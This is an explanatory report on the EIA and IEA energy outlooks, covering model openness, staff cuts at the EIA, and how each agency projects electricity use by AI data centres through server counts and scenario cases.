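The EIA began work on Project BlueSky, a successor to NEMS, in 2022 and published a prototype in 2024. The prototype works with free software and has three small modules, for electricity, hydrogen and homes, all written in Python. It can solve the modules in turn, as NEMS does, or combine them into a single mathematical problem, which should be faster. The EIA considered doing the same with NEMS, but that would have meant rewriting every module in one language while keeping much of the old design.

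The prototype can also estimate, without a new run, how much each result would change if an input changed slightly. This is nearly the same as the pass-through test for hardwired assumptions. In a full-scale model, it would let a reader see within minutes which inputs a projection depends on, at least for small changes.

The EIA's BlueSky model exists only as a prototype, and its data don't describe any real country. In January 2025 the EIA still planned to begin the full version that year, according to its page for the *BlueSky Prototype*. It released version 1.1 in April. The last recorded change to the code was made on 10 April 2025, a day before the deadline for staff to accept a government resignation offer. The project page, EIA's *BlueSky* (2024), now says the EIA has paused development because of "current resource constraints", and a copy from early 2026 shows no new code.

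Few outsiders had taken part by then. The copy lists nine questions or problem reports from four people, and all eight sets of code changes submitted through the site came from EIA staff. This is weak evidence against open models in general, because people have little reason to look for errors in a prototype without real data.

The EIA now seems to be updating NEMS instead of replacing it. The EIA's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, its budget request, doesn't mention BlueSky. It proposes to join NEMS to the agency's world model and use them to produce a medium-term outlook every year and a long-term outlook every two years. The agency also plans to move more of NEMS into Python, which should make the code easier to read. But the request doesn't include the simpler, faster modules that the working paper called for to study uncertainty.

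### Staff losses and missing editions

The EIA chose to skip the AEO in 2024. Power Progress' *EIA* (2023) reports that the agency said it needed better ways to model technologies such as hydrogen and carbon capture. The EIA's *FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025) lists 371 full-time posts for 2024.

In 2025 the Trump administration cut the federal workforce, and the EIA went from 353 posts in fiscal year 2025 to 246 in 2026. Latitude Media cites a higher figure from Reuters, that over 40% of the staff had left or accepted buyouts by April 2025. The EIA's total budget stayed at $135 million, so it could raise its budget for outside help with modelling and analysis from $9.1 million to $11.3 million. The agency is still modelling, but more of the people who understand its models may now work elsewhere. The American Statistical Association downgraded its rating of the agency's resources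 to "weak".

The AEO2025 came out in April 2025 as a set of tables with a short explanation of methods. ProPublica's *The Latest Trump and DOGE Casualty* reports that the EIA had deleted a nearly finished analysis, 53 pages long in draft. Employees said the agency feared that the findings, which included rapid growth in renewables, would make it a target. An EIA spokesman said the agency wanted to publish the results as soon as possible. Outsiders can still compare the projections in the tables with later events, but they mainly lost the EIA's explanation of its results.

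In an internal email obtained by ProPublica, the manager in charge of the EIA's International Energy Outlook told staff to assume that there would be no 2025 edition, because too many experts had left. She also asked for an "all hands-on-deck" effort to record how the models worked before more people went. The written documentation evidently left out a lot of what people need to know to run the models, which makes them harder for outsiders to check. In August 2025 the agency said the outlook might appear in January 2026, according to Reuters' *US energy data agency, after staff cuts, delays reports on uranium* (2025). The AEO2026 still relied on the 2023 edition for foreign solar and wind capacity.

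The AEO has recovered better than many people might have expected. The EIA produced the 2026 edition, with a full written analysis and 11 cases, with about a third fewer staff positions than it had in 2024.

### What the IEA publishes, sells and withholds

The IEA publishes the text of the WEO, its model documentation and a file of "selected key data inputs" for free. The most detailed part of the file covers power plants, with projected building and running costs by region for each scenario. The IEA says its model contains more than 800 technologies, but for many of those other than power plants it gives only a few examples.

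The IEA also publishes some results for free and sells others. The free data for WEO-2025 include world totals for all three main scenarios and selected figures for key regions and countries. Buyers of the *World Energy Outlook 2025 Extended Dataset* (2025) get much more detail for the CPS and STEPS, but only world totals for the NZE. The IEA withholds the data behind eight of the report's charts even from buyers.

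The choice of which years to publish is a bigger obstacle to checking the projections. The model calculates every year to 2050, but the projections in both datasets start in 2035. The report's text and charts include some earlier figures, such as unsold LNG in 2030, but it will be almost a decade before anyone can check the datasets' projections against events. The EIA publishes NEMS results for every year, so anyone can see within a year or two where the AEO is going wrong.

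Under the IEA's licence, a company or researcher who wants to use scenario data "in any type of modelling" to create new data needs a separate agreement and must pay an extra fee. The IEA's example is a firm that scores investment portfolios against climate goals. The same terms apply to the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026 Extended Dataset*. The fees presumably help pay for the work, but they also discourage some of the people best placed to find inconsistencies.

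The demand for openness applies equally to the IEA, since governments plan around its scenarios. DeCarolis, Hunter and Sreepathi cite an advisory group to the European Commission, which said in 2011 that PRIMES, a private model, should be made public because the EU's energy plan for 2050 relied on its results. Fatih Birol, then the IEA's chief economist, co-wrote the group's report. He now runs the IEA, which hasn't made its own model public.

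The IEA's description of the GEC Model gives no reason for keeping the code private. It instead cites review by experts inside and outside the agency and close contact with other modelling groups. Expert reviewers can spot an implausible cost or growth rate, but a reviewer who sees only inputs and results would probably miss a limit set in the code, especially if the results looked reasonable.

One obstacle to outside checks is that the IEA uses commercial databases, including S&P Global's lists of power plants, which it probably can't publish. The EIA has the same problem with S&P Global's economic model and handles it by publishing everything else.

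### Would openness have prevented the errors?

The EIA has long been more open than the IEA, but it still projected too little solar power. The main reason was its current-law rule, which kept wind and solar output flat in the AEOs of 2010 to 2015, according to Nystrom. The agency had chosen that rule deliberately and disclosed it, so openness couldn't correct the error.

Nystrom writes that the EIA's outlooks from 2020 to 2023 projected too much wind and solar power, even though outsiders had been running the agency's model, NEMS, for more than 20 years. Open code helps even less with checking oil prices and economic growth, which come from outside the model.

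Outsiders could also spot some of the IEA's errors, such as its outdated solar costs, without seeing any code, because the IEA published its assumptions. But the IEA still had to act on the criticism. The EIA can be slow to act too. It kept underestimating renewables for years after the version of NEMS in which Koomey and his colleagues found the limits on wind.

Openness has clearly helped people find out why a projection went wrong. Wilkerson and colleagues could measure how much hurdle rates affect energy use in buildings because they could run NEMS. Critics still disagree about what caused the IEA's flat solar projections, and a few dozen runs of the old model could largely settle the question.

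Access to a model also protects modellers from bad criticism. Häfele and Rogner refuted one of Keepin's claims about the IIASA scenarios by rerunning the model. If they had been unable to run it, readers would have had to decide whom to trust on that point.

Openness also lets outsiders rerun an old model with the input values that actually occurred. In 2035 a researcher could do this with the version of NEMS now on GitHub. They would first have to get decades-old software working, so the EIA would help a lot by archiving a version that runs on free tools. Only the IEA could run this test on the GEC Model.

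## How do the outlooks project electricity use by AI data centres?

Both agencies estimate how many servers will be running and multiply by the electricity each one uses. In the AEO2026, American servers use 446 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2050 in the Counterfactual Baseline and 818 TWh in the High Electricity Demand case, up from about 100 TWh in 2025. The IEA projects that data centres worldwide will use 950 TWh in 2030, about twice as much as in 2025. The IEA's figure depends heavily on how many chips manufacturers can deliver in the next few years. The EIA's figures depend mostly on a growth rate that is much the same in both cases until 2040, so the gap between the cases is a poor guide to the next 15 years.

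### How NEMS counts servers

A data centre is a building or room full of servers, which are computers that do work for other computers over a network. AI servers contain graphics processors (GPUs) and typically draw several times as much power as ordinary servers.

Until the AEO2026, the commercial module of NEMS counted servers together with office computers. According to the EIA's *Electricity use for commercial computing could surpass space cooling, ventilation* (2025), the AEO2025 projected that their combined share of commercial electricity use would rise from 8% in 2024 to 20% in 2050, without any extra assumption about the spread of AI. The AEO2026 counts servers separately. The EIA's *Data center server energy use grows across the commercial building stock* (2026) projects that servers' share of commercial electricity use will rise from 7% in 2025 to 22–33% in 2050.

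The EIA starts from the number of servers installed and the power each draws, rather than from floor space as it does for heating. Its server data come from a 2024 report by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. It then distributes the servers among regions and types of building according to a 2018 survey, and assumes that a square foot of data centre needs almost three times as much cooling as other commercial space. Demand from servers is nearly constant day and night, so 446 TWh a year means about 51 gigawatts at any moment.

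The growth in the number of AI servers is set outside the model, not calculated from what a server would cost and earn. The published assumptions also include nothing that would slow installations if transformers or grid connections ran short.

### Two cases that separate after 2040

| | Counterfactual Baseline | High Electricity Demand |
|---|---|---|
| Number of AI servers | Grows exponentially to 2040, then linearly | Grows exponentially to 2050 |
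| AI share of all servers in 2050 | 30% | 60% |
| All servers in 2050 | 60 million | 113 million |
| Efficiency gains beyond past trends | Power draw falls 10% every three years after 2040 | None |
| Server electricity in 2050 | 446 TWh | 818 TWh |

Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year, while linear growth adds the same amount. Both cases also include the efficiency gains already in past trends, along with a shift towards AI servers with more GPUs.

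The EIA says that AI servers draw 40% more power in 2050 in the high case. That gap seems to come entirely from the extra efficiency assumption, which the high case leaves out. Cutting power draw by 10% every three years multiplies it by $0.9^{10/3} \approx 0.70$ over ten years, so without those cuts the draw is $1/0.70 \approx 1.4$ times as high.

A simple calculation gives a rough idea of the years in between. Commercial buildings use a little over a third of American electricity, so the servers' 7% was about 100 TWh in 2025. To reach 818 TWh in 2050, that has to grow by about 8.8% a year. If the Baseline follows the same path to 2040 and then switches to linear growth with the extra efficiency gains, it reaches 467 TWh in 2050, within 5% of the EIA's figure. The approximation gives:

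| Server electricity (TWh) | Counterfactual Baseline | High Electricity Demand |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | about 150 | about 150 |
| 2040 | about 350 | about 350 |
| 2050 (EIA's figures) | 446 | 818 |

The two cases seem to stay close for a long time. In both, commercial buildings pass their 2003 record for electricity use per square foot in 2031 or 2032. The exact yearly results, which will differ somewhat, are in the EIA's *Projections Tables for Side Cases* (2026) and the matching Baseline tables.

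The EIA's published server figures are hard to reconcile. Its description of the cases puts server electricity use in 2050 at 800 and 1,440 TWh, not 446 and 818. The server counts don't fit the totals either. The high case has nearly four times as many AI servers as the Baseline, each drawing 40% more power, so AI servers should use about five times as much electricity. But the total for all servers rises by only 84%. Assuming ordinary servers are the same in both cases, an AI server in the Baseline would have to use about half as much electricity as an ordinary one, which contradicts the EIA's description of AI servers. One of the published inputs is probably wrong or mislabelled, and someone with the NEMS code could find out which.

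### Which assumption matters most?

The same approximation can show how far server electricity in 2040 depends on each assumption:

| Change to the assumptions | Server electricity in 2040 | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 353 TWh | – |
| Exponential growth ends in 2035 and becomes linear | 333 TWh | −6% |
| Extra efficiency gains start in 2035 | 296 TWh | −16% |
| Extra efficiency gains start in 2025 | 208 TWh | −41% |
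| Growth stops completely in 2035 | 232 TWh | −34% |
| Growth of 12% a year instead of 8.8% | 547 TWh | +55% |
| Growth of 15% a year | 814 TWh | +131% |

Ending exponential growth five years early makes little difference, because at this rate, five years of linear growth is similar to five years of exponential growth. The growth rate matters far more. A rate of 15% a year is not extreme, since servers' electricity use grew about that fast between 2020 and 2025, roughly doubling. If that continued, servers would use as much electricity in 2040 as they do in 2050 in the high case.

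Growth at that pace may well not last 15 years, but neither case tests it, so the High Electricity Demand case is high only for the 2040s. This result is mostly an input by the test for hardwired assumptions, because the model does little more than compound a chosen growth rate.

### What this does to total electricity use

American electricity use was nearly flat for 15 years and then grew by 2.1% a year over the last five. In the AEO2026, the EIA projects growth of 0.9% to 1.6% a year, from 4,195 TWh in 2025 to between 5,250 and 6,240 TWh in 2050. No case continues the recent rate, which would bring use to about 7,050 TWh. The EIA's short-term forecast, as reported by the Arizona Daily Star, puts use at 4,349 TWh in 2027, a rise of about 1.8% a year.

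The high case is at the top of the range. Its servers use 372 TWh more than the Baseline's in 2050, and cooling takes another 84 TWh. Together, that is about the output of 58 large nuclear reactors. Electricity use grows at almost the same rate in the High Economic Growth case, 1.5% a year, but that requires the whole economy to grow faster.

In its press release for the AEO2026, the EIA (2026) calls data centres the emerging "dominant driver" of long-term growth in electricity use. This is doubtful for the Baseline, in which servers add about 350 TWh by 2050. Removing the vehicle emission standards lowers electricity sales by 9%, or roughly 500 TWh, and some electric cars remain even then. So electric vehicles add more than servers if the standards stay. The description fits the high case better and may fit the cases without the standards.

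### How the IEA projects data centres

The IEA set out its method in *Energy and AI*, a report of April 2025. In outline, it calculates

$$E = N \times P \times u \times 8{,}760 \times \text{PUE}$$

Here $N$ is the number of servers, $P$ the maximum power of each, $u$ the average share of that power in use, and 8,760 the hours in a year. PUE (power usage effectiveness) is a data centre's total electricity use divided by what its computing equipment uses, so multiplying by it includes cooling and other overheads. For example, a million AI servers of 10 kilowatts each, running at 60% of maximum power on average, use about 53 TWh a year. With a PUE of 1.3, their data centres use 68 TWh.

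A 10% error in any of the terms produces a 10% error in projected electricity use, but the IEA can observe some of them. PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030* reports that a "key input" is the near-term projection of server shipments. Servers last for several years, so most of those running in 2027 are already installed or on order. By 2035 almost none of today's servers will be left, so the IEA has to assume how many new ones companies will buy.

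The 2025 report therefore has four cases:

| Case | Main assumption | World data centre use in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | Faster adoption of AI, fewer bottlenecks | Over 1,700 TWh |
| Base | Current industry outlook and regulation | About 1,200 TWh |
| High Efficiency | Better chips, software and cooling | About 970 TWh |
| Headwinds | Slower adoption, more bottlenecks | About 700 TWh |

After ten years, the highest figure is about 2.4 times the lowest. This range reflects the uncertainty much better than two cases that barely differ before 2040.

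The IEA's Base Case is questionable after 2030. In it, data centres' electricity use rises from 415 TWh in 2024 to 945 TWh in 2030, an average increase of 88 TWh a year, but then grows by only about 51 TWh a year to 2035. A slowdown is possible, but this one begins roughly when order books stop being a useful guide to demand. The IEA's old solar projections also levelled off just after the latest data available at the time.

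#### The 2026 update

The IEA has hardly changed its central projection since. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the summary of its 2026 report on the subject, projects that data centres will use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity, up from 485 TWh in 2025. The earlier report projected 945 TWh for 2030. Total use grew by 17% in 2025, in line with the IEA's projection, though one year is a short test. Use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50%. They used about a third of the total in 2025 and will use about half by 2030, according to IEA figures cited in Climate Interactive's *Data centers and artificial intelligence in En-ROADS*.

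The projection moved little even though the largest technology companies invested over $400 billion in 2025 and the IEA expected that to rise another 75% in 2026. Investment takes time to produce working data centres. The IEA's slides *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) list shortages or long waits for gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, power lines, memory chips and advanced chip packaging. The IEA expects the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. It concludes that these bottlenecks make very fast growth before 2030 less likely, but that demand after 2030 could be higher than it previously thought, once suppliers have caught up.

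The IEA reports that the electricity used per AI task has recently fallen by at least 90% a year. If AI-focused data centres still used 50% more electricity in 2025, they did at least 15 times as much work, measured in tasks of the same kind. Some of the increase came from new uses, such as generating video or having an AI agent carry out a long task, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much electricity as a simple text answer. A projection based on tasks would have to predict both the fall in electricity per task and the growth in work. These changes are enormous and largely cancel out, so a modest error in either would make the projection badly wrong. A projection based on the number of chips avoids this problem as long as the industry can sell every chip it makes.

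#### Effects through the economy

AI could also raise energy use by making the economy grow faster. The IEA estimates that this would add 1–4% to world energy demand in 2035. Even the low end is roughly as much energy as data centres use in the Base Case. But the IEA also estimates that known uses of AI could save over 13 exajoules by 2035, about 3% of the energy that final users consume, if companies overcome the obstacles to adopting them.

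Neither outlook allows for much of an economic boom from AI. The main WEO scenarios all assume the same GDP path, and even in the AEO2026's high-growth case, GDP grows only as fast as it has on average since 2000.

### How other estimates compare

The IEA's projection of how much electricity data centres will use worldwide in 2030 is close to those of other analysts. The research firm Gartner projected in November 2025 that their use would rise from 448 TWh in 2025 to 980 TWh in 2030. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the IEA and Gartner both rely on similar information about server sales.

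The EIA's projection for the United States looks low. The Berkeley laboratory's 2024 report, from which the EIA takes its data on servers, estimates that American data centres used 176 TWh in 2023 and would use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028. In *Energy and AI*, the IEA projects roughly 420 TWh in 2030. These totals include cooling and other equipment, and the IEA says that servers account for about 60% of a data centre's electricity. Servers would therefore use about 195 to 350 TWh in 2028 by the laboratory's estimate and 250 TWh in 2030 by the IEA's. The approximation of the EIA's path gives about 130 TWh in 2028 and 150 TWh in 2030, and it doesn't reach 250 TWh until about 2036. The approximation could be off by a few years, but that would hardly close the gap.

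The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Data Center Power Play appendix* (2026) describes low and high projections to 2050 by the consultancy Evolved Energy Research, which took its growth rates from a review of existing studies. The consultancy's main addition is to place half of the new data centres after 2030 in states that already have many and the other half where its model projects cheap electricity. A new estimate therefore isn't always independent evidence of how fast demand will grow, since several estimates may repeat the same few growth rates.

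### The internet scare of 1999

Forecasters have overestimated the electricity use of computers before. In May 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that the internet already used about 8% of American electricity. They thought it reasonable to project that half the grid would be powering the digital economy within a decade. Mills later became head of the National Center for Energy Analytics, the think tank that accuses the IEA of underestimating oil demand.

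Jonathan Koomey, then at the Berkeley laboratory, and his colleagues checked Huber and Mills's 8% estimate by going through the equipment piece by piece, and found it about eight times too high. Huber and Mills had assumed, for instance, that a typical computer and its accessories drew about 1,000 watts, when a PC and monitor of the time drew about 150. A later study from the laboratory estimated that all office and network equipment used about 2% of the country's electricity. A decade after the article, data centres still used only about 2%.

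This is a good reason to distrust a projection that multiplies a guess about power per device by a guess about the number of devices. It is a weaker reason to doubt the figures for 2025, because analysts now have much better data on servers, and the IEA tracks the construction of large data centres by satellite. Projections of future use are still open to the same mistake, because developers announce many projects they never build, and adding up the announcements gives too high a total.

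In the 2010s, more efficient servers and larger, better-run data centres kept American data centre electricity use nearly flat for years while the amount of computing rose sharply. Projections that extended that flat trend would have been too low. Synapse Energy Economics' *AEO 2026 shows the growing importance of electricity affordability across the economy* finds that both the AEO2025 and the AEO2026 project much more electricity generation than the AEO2023 did, and names data centres and electric vehicles among the reasons.
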